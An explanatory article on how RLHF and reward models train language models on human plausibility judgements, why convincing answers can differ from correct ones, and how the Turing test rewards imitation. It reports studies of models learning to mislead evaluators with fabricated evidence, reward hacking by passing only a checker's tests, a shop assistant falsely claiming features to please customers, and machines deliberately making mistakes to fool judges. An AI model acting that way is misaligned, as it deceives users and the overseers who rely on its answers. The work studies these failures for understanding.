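# Training language models on human plausibility judgements: persuasion, imitation and accuracy

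## How language models are trained on human judgements

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train them to predict text and then adjust them so that people find their answers useful. Much of that adjustment relies on plausibility judgements, in which a person decides whether an answer seems right or good without knowing the truth for certain. The best-known method of training on these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for ChatGPT in 2022, and most chatbot developers have since adopted it in some form.

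Evaluators can accept a wrong answer because the evidence for it looks convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a reading-comprehension question correctly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too long to read closely in that time. One question was about redirecting money to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The correct answer was that this could improve the publications, but the model chose the other option, that publishers would end up with more funds. It supported this with what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and gains of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion for the American. The evaluator wrote: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."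 Wen and colleagues classify the evidence as fabricated. Even if the figures were real, they would not support the answer, because they concern national economies, not publishers' income.

When a person approves an answer and that verdict is used in training, it counts as evidence that the answer was good, and training makes similar answers more common. But people may approve an answer because it is correct or only because it looks correct, and the verdict alone is not enough to tell which. How far training on such verdicts raises accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, rather than only the model's ability to win approval, depends in large part on how the verdicts are used.

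### From predicting text to comparing answers

The first stage, pretraining, uses no verdicts. The developer runs the model over a vast body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token comes next. The resulting model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised up to November 2026, gives an example from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model wrote George W. Bush and then continued with state governors, executive orders and a note on the Gregorian calendar.

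The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, gives the model examples to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, known as labelers. They wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some their own and some submitted by customers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token. This training makes the model more likely to answer a prompt.

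Imitation is limited because people have to write every example, and the examples show only what to do, not what to avoid. Comparing answers is easier than writing them, so in the third stage the labelers ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so this method produces many comparisons for relatively little work.

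The labelers recorded preferences, and Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often not correct, only clearer, safer, more helpful or less wrong than the alternatives shown. A pair of answers goes into the data even if both are false. Any two labelers agreed about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The labelers' instructions also mattered. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, they instead asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

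### The reward model

The comparisons cover only answers that somebody has already ranked. To score new ones, the developer fits a reward model: a language model altered so that, given a prompt and an answer, it outputs a single number. The usual link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), and the gap between them is d = r(A) − r(B), then

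P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If two answers have the same score, people are equally likely to prefer either one. If the scores differ by 1, people prefer the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these percentages, so a score has no meaning by itself and is not the probability that an answer is correct.

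Training fits the reward model's scores to the labelers' choices. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeler's actual choice. The loss is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, and about 1.31 if it scores it one point below, in which case the adjustment to the parameters is larger. Over tens of thousands of prompts, the scores come to reflect whatever features of an answer went along with being chosen. These include correctness, to the extent that labelers noticed it and cared about it, and may include length and a confident tone.

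Reward models are often wrong about which choice a labeler will make. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the unseen labelers' choices, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices they had trained on. The labelers agreed with each other at about the same rate, so a reward model of this sort predicts a labeler's choice roughly as well as another labeler would.

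### Reinforcement learning, and a simpler alternative

The last stage needs no new human labels. OpenAI had the language model answer about 31,000 prompts, scored the answers with the reward model, and adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

Without a restraint, this would push the policy towards anything the reward model happens to score highly, including text unlike anything the labelers ever compared, where the scores are little better than guesses. The standard restraint is a penalty for straying from the starting model, which here is the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

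r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β is a weight that the developer sets. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If β is 0.1, an answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the starting model did loses about 0.23 points of reward. A small β therefore means strong optimisation pressure, because the policy can move further from the starting model to raise its score.

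Lambert's *Lecture 9* (2026) calls this penalty the main tool used in practice against over-optimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while real quality falls. But the penalty limits only how far the policy moves from the starting model, so training can make a wrong but persuasive answer more common with little penalty if the starting model already gives it fairly often.

The procedure achieved what its makers wanted. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Truthfulness also improved. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained invented material in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labelers judged this too, but they could compare the answers with the source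 text, which is much easier than most checks. So approval and accuracy can rise together, at least when labelers are able to check the answers.

A developer can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, the policy produces N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. A larger N increases the optimisation pressure, much as a smaller β does in training. With N at 16, the chosen answer sits on average at about the 94th percentile of what the policy would produce, as ranked by the reward model. The system has to generate N answers for every one it delivers, which takes more computing. Rejection sampling, as Lambert uses the term, also fine-tunes the model on the selected answers, commonly picking from 10 to 30 or more per prompt.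 Because best-of-N changes no parameters and is simple to analyse, researchers often use it as a baseline for more elaborate methods.

### Correctness, the human verdict and the trained proxy

Wen and colleagues distinguish three measures of a model's output: whether it is correct, how a person with limited time judges it, and how a trained proxy for that judgement, usually a reward model, scores it.

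Developers would like to optimise for true correctness, but establishing it on hard material takes a lot of work. Three to five people, working without a time limit, settled the right choice for each reading question. For a companion set of programming problems, people without time limits had written an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. Labels of this quality are practical for a benchmark of fixed questions, but not for the new, open-ended answers that a policy keeps producing in training.

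Human judgements cost less when raters work quickly. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and paid $1.50 to $3 for each verdict on a reading question. Even at that pace, human judgement is too slow for reinforcement learning. At three minutes per verdict, judging one answer to each of OpenAI's 31,000 prompts would take 1,550 hours, and the policy would have changed long before the raters finished. Developers therefore use people to build the training data and to evaluate finished models, but not in the training loop itself.

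Lambert estimates that good human preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Developers use the data to build a reward model because each score then takes only a run of that model, so they can have as many scores as training needs. But the reward model imitates human judgements imperfectly, and those judgements can themselves be wrong, so Lambert describes reward-model accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy". The first kind of error is easier to find. If a policy exploits a quirk of the reward model alone, people can often see that the output is bad and reject it, but if it exploits a weakness that the reward model learned from people, the output looks good to the people checking it too.

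The programming problems provide a rough measure of these distances. There were too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so Wen and colleagues wrote a proxy by hand. A pilot study had shown that the evaluators, who were students with Python experience, mostly tried a few simple tests, averaging 2.4 per program. The proxy therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 among the evaluators themselves. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with their verdicts. Passing two easy tests thus predicted a student's approval better than correctness did, although the size of the difference should be interpreted cautiously because the proxy was built to resemble what evaluators do.

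### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a developer can replace the learned reward model with a verifiable reward, which comes from automatically checking the result. The check might test whether a final number matches a known answer, code passes its tests, or a proof checker accepts a proof. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that such a check returns the same score every time, almost instantly and at nearly no cost, and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, though not immune. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out that a verifiable reward favours wrong answers when someone has specified the check badly, whereas a learned reward may favour them because it reproduces its raters' judgements quite faithfully. Most requests for advice, explanation or prose have no such automatic check,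 which limits where the method can be used.

Current training combines human preferences with verifiable rewards. Lambert identifies the turning point as Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024. The institute fine-tuned it on about a million examples, trained it on about a million preference pairs, and finished with reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek relied more heavily on verifiable rewards for R1, running large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable reasoning problems. The last round of training added preference reward models for general requests, alongside verifiable rewards for reasoning.

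DeepSeek's next generation of models moved further from the 2022 recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, says that the developers still use rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, they replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with the policy itself. The policy scores answers against written rubrics, and the developers train it to judge and to answer together. The report describes the scoring as highly robust and the need for human annotation as minimal. Human judgements still enter through the rubrics and the remaining annotations, but a much smaller number of them now guides much more of the training. It is hard to say how typical this is of the leading American models, because their developers have not published full recipes. Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data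 in the latest models as unknown.

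## The difference between a convincing answer and a correct one

A person who cannot check an answer will accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. The approval rate, meaning the share of all answers that the judge accepts as correct, therefore depends on accuracy, a, and on two other quantities. The acceptance rate, t, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

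approval = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 40 correct and 20 wrong, so the model's approval rate is 60%. The judge makes 30 mistakes, rejecting 10 correct answers and accepting 20 wrong ones.

Suppose that training raises approval to 70%. The model may have become more accurate. If accuracy rises to 0.75 and the judge still accepts the same shares of correct and wrong answers, the judge accepts 60 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Or the model's wrong answers may have become more convincing. If accuracy stays at 0.50 and f rises to 0.60, the judge accepts 40 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. Approval is 70% in both cases, but the judge's error rate falls to 25% in the first case and rises to 40% in the second. Of the answers the judge accepts, 86%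 are correct in the first case and 57% in the second. The approval rate alone can't distinguish the two cases. That requires a standard independent of the judge, such as the full sets of programming tests that Wen and colleagues used.

By the same formula, one more percentage point of accuracy adds t − f points of approval, here 0.4, because it replaces a wrong answer that the judge would have accepted 40% of the time with a correct one that the judge accepts 80% of the time. One more point of false acceptance adds 1 − a points, here 0.5. If the judge cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones, t equals f and greater accuracy adds nothing. The incentive to make wrong answers convincing is therefore strongest on hard questions, where the model is often wrong and the judge has trouble telling correct answers from wrong ones. Experiments are needed to show how training responds to that incentive,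 because one change may be much easier for a model to learn than the other.

### A test for surface gaming

Surface gaming means winning approval through a surface feature, such as length, confidence or formatting, rather than through correctness. The effects of surface features and correctness are hard to separate in ordinary data. Longer answers might win more approval because length impresses people, or because careful answers tend to be longer and are more often right.

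An experimenter can separate the effect of sounding convincing from the effect of being correct by changing one at a time. To test confidence, the experimenter shows judges a hesitant and a confident version of the same answer. Then the experimenter keeps the confident wording and replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. If the judges' verdicts change with the wording but hardly change with correctness, a model can win approval by sounding confident. Usually both will have some effect, so the experimenter needs to compare their sizes.

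In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, half on social situations and half on general common sense, and chose the standard answer and one wrong answer to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. The arguments contained no new evidence, only circumstances that would matter if true. People then rated each answer from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"), with five ratings for each combination of answer and argument.

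On the social questions, people who saw no argument rated wrong answers about 2.3 on average and standard answers about 4.1. An argument in favour raised the wrong answers to 2.8, an increase much smaller than the original gap. Arguments against had a larger effect, lowering the standard answers to 2.7, slightly below the wrong answers with an argument in their favour. In the same comparison on the common-sense questions, the standard answers stayed ahead, at 3.3 to 2.9. One-sided arguments could therefore remove the standard answers' advantage on the social questions and most of it on the common-sense questions, even though the raters knew the subject as well as anyone.

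### Lying, bullshit and related terms

The formula and the test don't refer to what a model believes or intends, but some words for misleading answers do, which matters when people apply those words to a machine.

Experimenters measure persuasion only by its effect, which is that someone accepts a claim they did not accept before. A good teacher persuades students of true things. To lie, a person must believe that a claim is false and make it in order to get someone else to believe it.

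In *On bullshit*, first published in 1986, Harry Frankfurt (1988) described a speaker who is neither honest nor lying. His example is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers and the divine guidance they received. The orator wants his audience to think he is a patriot with deep feelings about his country. He isn't trying to deceive them about American history and doesn't much care what they believe about it. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but this speaker is indifferent to whether what he says is true, and he hides that indifference from his audience.

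Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compared it to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy and still be fake because of how it was made. He nonetheless thought bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", because people who get used to saying whatever suits them may lose the habit of attending to the facts. He also thought people can't avoid bullshitting when they have to talk about things they don't know. Chatbots are often in a similar position, since users can ask them anything and usually expect an answer. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* quotes a later account in which Frankfurt added that bullshitters care mainly about whether their words succeed in manipulating opinions. That nearly describes a model whose training rewards approval.

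Other terms describe outputs or rewards and need no theory of the model's mind. In *Output first*, a philosophy talk on this debate, Wyatt quotes OpenAI researchers who define a hallucination as a case where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Sycophancy means endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear when it is false or unsound. A researcher can detect it by changing the user's stated opinion and checking whether the answer changes too. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly as insincere flattery and agreement, and insincerity would require the model to believe something other than what it outputs. In reward hacking, a policy earns a high score in a way that defeats the developer's purpose in using that score, for example by writing a program that passes the two tests a checker runs but fails all the others.

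| Term | What makes it so | Must the claim be false? | Belief or intention it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Someone comes to accept a claim | No | None, if only the effect counts |
| Lying | A speaker asserts what they believe to be false | On some accounts | Belief that it is false, and intent to deceive |
| Bullshit | A speaker doesn't care whether a claim is true, and hides this | No | Intent to hide the indifference |
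| Sycophancy | An answer endorses what the user thinks or wants to hear | False or unsound | None |
| Hallucination | A model confidently gives an untrue answer | Yes | None |
| Reward hacking | A policy scores well but defeats the purpose of the score | No | Only the developer's |

Several terms can fit the same answer. The answer about open-access publishers was a hallucination because it fabricated economists and figures, and it persuaded the evaluator. Whether it was also a lie or bullshit depends on whether a language model can have beliefs and intentions and, if so, what they were.

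### The case for calling language models bullshitters

The simplest argument is that pretraining favours likely text, which is only sometimes true, and never checks a claim against the world. Some philosophers avoid relying on a theory of machine intentions by distinguishing hard bullshit, in which the speaker means to mislead people about his aims, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. On this view, language models produce at least soft bullshit, whether or not they have intentions.

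In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that RLHF rewards models for seeming reliable and so produces "bullshit without bullshitter". In one of the paper's examples, a model assigns a 70% probability to each of 50 answers, and 35 turn out to be correct. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right. But if every reply reads "The answer is X", users cannot see the doubt and will be wrong 30% of the time if they trust the replies. So a model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still mislead people through its wording.

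DeVilling goes further and argues that truth has no influence on the reward, because human preferences reflect only things like fluency, helpfulness and tone. This is too strong, because accuracy raises approval as long as judges accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. With InstructGPT, accuracy and approval rose together where labelers could check answers against a source. The argument is stronger for questions that raters can't check.

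Others have tried to measure the phenomenon. Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, applied statistical analysis to text. This can identify a style, but style alone cannot show whether a claim depended on the facts. Liang and colleagues measured something closer to indifference. For each statement they recorded p, the probability that the model assigned to its being true when they put it as a multiple-choice question, and y, which is 1 if the model's answer to the user claimed it was true and 0 if the answer claimed it was false. Their Bullshit Index is

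BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. Take four statements, two that the model rates as 90% likely and two that it rates as 10% likely. If its answers affirm the likely pair and deny the unlikely pair, r is 1 and the index is 0. If they do the reverse, r is −1 and the index is again 0, since a consistent liar's claims also depend on what the liar believes. If they affirm one statement from each pair, r is 0 and the index is 1. A model that is sincerely mistaken gets a low score, so the index separates honest error from indifference.

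The main experiment used a simulated shop in which an assistant, built on one of Meta's small Llama models, helped a customer who could see only the prices. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had a feature the customer wanted, that it lacked the feature, or nothing about the feature. After training on customer satisfaction, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 21% to 85% when the assistant had no information about it, and from 12% to 68% when the assistant had been told it was missing. The index rose by 0.285, and more than 80% of the answers now got the top satisfaction rating. The model's multiple-choice responses suggested that it could still identify the facts, but its answers to customers depended on them less.

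These effects are large, but the setting was almost designed to produce them, because the product was the cheapest on offer, the customer couldn't check, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction. Liang and colleagues also had an AI judge look for four rhetorical habits: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. All four rose by 27 to 58% in the shop but by only 8 to 10% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with AI assistants. People asked to spot the same habits agreed with each other little more than by chance, so these smaller differences are less certain. Paltering harmed the customers most after training, and it is also the hardest of the four to catch by checking accuracy, since every sentence may be true.

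A more recent experiment suggests that models are not indifferent to the truth by default. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three open models, Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen, under instructions to tell the truth, to lie or to bullshit. When told to tell the truth, the models chose the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time and generally produced the least reasoning text. They produced the most under one of the other two instructions. So on questions they could answer, departing from the truth took more reasoning. But the models followed the instruction to bullshit in different ways, and bullshit produced on request may not resemble any that a model learns to produce in training.

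### Objections to the label

The most basic objection to calling language models' output bullshit is that it is a category error. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, points out that wind in the trees may sound like "shhh" but does not tell anyone to be quiet, because the wind has no intentions. If language models have no intentions either, they do not assert anything. They therefore cannot produce even soft bullshit, which requires a speaker who is indifferent to the truth of what they assert.

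Fisher proposes a replacement, mindless bullshitting, which means making a claim in response to a factual question without having assessed whether it is true. The definition depends on how the claim was produced, not on the speaker's attitudes. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond, and it gave a detailed story about a garden party in the summer of 1992. When Fisher asked the same question in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of such an event. Fisher takes this as a sign that ChatGPT may have begun to check its answers, though two replies can't establish that. Fisher concludes that language models can bullshit but don't have to. Under this definition, a system that checks its answers against outside sources would no longer be bullshitting.

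The category objection weakens the label more than it weakens the shop experiment. Liang and colleagues also measured how strongly the assistant's claims depended on the facts they had given it, using a statistic that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The statistic fell from 0.58 to 0.27. This result doesn't depend on any assumption about what the model believed, and it is the part that matters to a customer.

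Wyatt also sets out a different problem, which Gunkel and Coghlan raised in a 2025 critique. If language models are simply indifferent to truth, everything they produce is bullshit. Wyatt contrasts two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent philosophy articles that don't exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Most people would call only the list bullshit. Gunkel and Coghlan add that developers fine-tune some models for correctness and that these models' answers do appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent is misleading.

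Wyatt therefore proposes to judge outputs rather than speakers. On this account, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. This gives the right verdict on both of Wyatt's cases and doesn't require a machine to have attitudes. But it seems to count a careful, honest mistake as bullshit if it doesn't advance the inquiry, and it doesn't count a lucky guess as bullshit if it helps. Frankfurt wanted the word to draw these distinctions, and anyone trying to predict a model's next answer needs them too.

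Other critics doubt that the term is useful. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the critique based on Frankfurt has implausible implications and that its rhetoric is counterproductive in education. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) limits the concept's scope, arguing that a chatbot's apology may be hollow without being bullshit in the original sense, because nobody expects an apology to track the truth as an assertion should. The same goes for poems and stories. For training on human judgements, the concept is useful for asking whether a model's claims change when the facts do, which the shop experiment tested.

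### Hard cases

Sometimes a model reaches the correct answer through a bad argument, such as an invalid proof or an invented citation. The approval formula counts this as a correct answer, and so does a reward that checks only the final result. But the same method may well fail on the next question, and a reader who trusts the argument has learned something false. If people are going to rely on the reasoning, evaluators need to measure its accuracy and false acceptance rate separately from those of the final answer.

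Flattery can make a user more likely to accept a true claim. If a chatbot praises the user's insight and then says something correct, the user who accepts it makes no mistake, and the answer is not sycophantic as defined above. But the same flattery would probably also make a user more likely to accept a false claim. Suppose it raises both t and f by ten points in the opening example. Approval rises from 60% to 70%, but the judge's error rate stays at 30%, because the judge accepts five more correct answers and five more wrong ones per hundred. Training on approval would reward the flattery even though it made neither the answers nor the judge more accurate.

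A clear explanation can also raise approval without changing the answer, so the first half of the test for surface gaming would flag it. But a good explanation shows why a correct answer is right, and should make the flaw in a wrong one easier to spot. If clearer writing raises t to 100% in the opening example and leaves f alone, approval is 70% again, but the error rate drops to 20%. If it instead raises t by 15 points and lowers f by 15, the error rate halves to 15% even though approval stays at 60%. An experimenter therefore has to test each feature on both correct and wrong answers, because a feature that informs the judge raises approval of correct answers and lowers approval of wrong ones, while one that sways the judge raises approval of both.

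Some questions have no standard of correctness beyond what people find plausible. For example, Palta and colleagues used a common-sense question about where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The standard answer, the bedroom, is "correct" only in the sense that people find it the most plausible choice. The nearest substitute for an independent measure of accuracy is the judgement of many people whom nobody has tried to persuade, and even that can differ from their judgement after hearing an argument. When people read an argument for a standard answer, their average rating of it fell by 0.26 points on the social questions and 0.44 on the others. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is only plausible and not very likely. A developer who trains on such ratings has to decide beforehand whether raters will see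 the answer alone or with the model's argument for it, because the two conditions can favour different answers.

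## The Turing test and the objection that it rewards deception

In some tests, a plausibility judgement is the final result and is not checked against an independent standard. The best known is the Turing test, an imitation test that a machine passes when a judge cannot tell its output from a human's. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, before anyone had written a program that could hold a conversation. People still disagree about whether it measures intelligence or skill at deception.

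### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game for three people. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, who are out of sight, and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator get it wrong. If asked about his hair, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman, but this gains her nothing, because the man can write the same.

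A machine then takes the man's part. Turing's criterion of success is whether the interrogator will now "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. Later in the paper he has a man play against the machine, so it is unclear whether the machine should pass for a woman or for a human. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, call these versions the gender test and the species test. Most people use "Turing test" to mean the species test. In both versions, the machine must convince the interrogator of a false claim about what it is, so its score is a false acceptance rate for that claim.

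Turing also made a prediction, which people often confuse with his criterion. He wrote that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Some contest organisers have since used the corresponding 30% error rate as a pass mark. But if interrogators are wrong in 40% of games between a man and a woman, a machine that deceives them in 30% falls short of Turing's criterion. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes a 1952 BBC discussion in which Turing described a looser standard. Under that standard, the machine passes if its pretence is "reasonably convincing" to a jury that sometimes questions a real man instead.

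Turing expected the machine to get things wrong on purpose. He considered the objection that an interrogator could set arithmetic problems and unmask the machine by its "deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

One of the paper's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After a pause of about 30 seconds, the answer given is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. The paper does not specify whether a person or a machine is answering, and it does not comment on the error, so readers cannot tell from it whether Turing intended the mistake.

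### From a judge's verdict to intelligence

Turing accepted that a machine might think in its own way and still lose. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly too, he noted, because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Failing the test therefore proves little. Turing's claim was about passing it, and Shieber sets out the reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a machine passes the test, it produces sensible replies to what the interrogator types.
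2. If a machine produces sensible replies to what an interrogator types, it is intelligent.
3. Therefore, if a machine passes the test, it is intelligent.

A gullible judge undermines the first premise by passing a machine whose replies are not sensible. No matter how good the judge is, a machine that produced sensible replies by some mindless method would undermine the second premise.

Turing defended the inference by pointing out that examiners already rely on it. In a viva voce, or oral examination, they question candidates to find out whether they understand a subject or have learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan,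 but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question builds on the previous answer, so a candidate who relies on memorised answers soon runs out of them.

In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson objected that the game tests one narrow performance, while thinking is evident in many. He imagined a game in which someone puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to guess whether a man or a woman has stepped on it. A box that dropped rocks on the foot might fool the player, but nobody would conclude that rocks can do what people do. Conversation is much broader than this game, however. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and this range lets an interrogator test the flexibility of behaviour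 that, in Shieber's summary, Gunderson found missing. The objection is stronger against conversations that are short or restricted to a single topic, and early programs did best in those.

### Winning by style

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychiatrist. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block's 1981 critique of the Turing test, explains its tricks. The program looked for key words and ranked them. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It turned "You don't agree with me" into "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" It also stored remarks containing words such as "my", so it could return to one when it found no key word in the latest message. If it had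 no stored remark either, it used a stock line such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?"

Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private. It helped that the program played a psychiatrist, who can keep a conversation going with questions, without stating any fact the patient could check. Block noted that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. But he thought it silly to make a machine's intelligence depend on how suspicious its judges were or how much they knew about computers.

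The Loebner Prize, which began in 1991, turned the test into an annual competition between programs. Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, reported on the first contest and argued that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. The organisers gave a minor prize each year to the best program, whether or not it could pass a full test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people on all sides conceded that entrants designed their programs solely to win that prize, with no thought that the same strategies would lead to a real pass. One winning program imitated a surface feature of human typing by sometimes mistyping a word on purpose, then backspacing and correcting it at human speed.

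### A machine of stored replies

Block's main argument holds even if the judges are not gullible. He assumed, for the sake of argument, an objective definition of a sensible reply, and then described a mindless machine that would satisfy it. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagined programmers listing every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by writing down what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this at every turn, matching the whole conversation so far.

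This machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence of the copier's own skill. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the machine produces it, which we can't observe directly in a conversation. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this.

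Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that it could not exist in our universe, and that a good interrogator could therefore rule it out. He compares the Turing test to an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a verifier questions a prover until the chance of error is tiny. For example, a prover might claim that two large networks of points and lines differ in more than how their points are labelled. The verifier secretly picks one at random, scrambles its labels and asks which one it was. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and will get ten rounds in a row right about once in a thousand attempts.

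In the same way, repeated tests can separate a general ability from luck. Suppose a machine counts as having the ability if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. The interrogator samples k conversations at random, and the machine passes if it replies sensibly in more than 75% of them. Shieber shows that the probability of a machine without the ability passing is less than

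e^(−k/16)

With 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷.

To rule out stored replies, Shieber compares the number of possible conversations with the amount of information that the universe could hold. English carries about one bit of information per character, so about 670 characters, or 140 words, allow roughly 2⁶⁷⁰ different conversations, which is about 10²⁰⁰. Shieber's deliberately generous estimate of the universe's storage capacity is also 10²⁰⁰ bits. A complete list of replies would therefore exceed that capacity for conversations lasting less than a minute at normal speaking speed. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, conversations of about 800 words would be enough to fill it. The machine would need stored replies for nearly all these conversations, even though the interrogator will not try them all, because there is no way to tell in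 advance which one will occur.

This answers Block's example without proving that everything that passes is intelligent, as Shieber acknowledges, since another objection might still succeed.

### How much depends on the questioner

An interactive proof convinces only the person who asks the questions, and only if that person chooses them freely. Shieber describes a "cooked demo", in which a demonstrator keeps to topics that a program handles well. The transcript may impress readers, but it is no evidence of how the program would answer other questions. He also presents a six-line program that can pass two tests at once by forwarding each judge's messages to the other.

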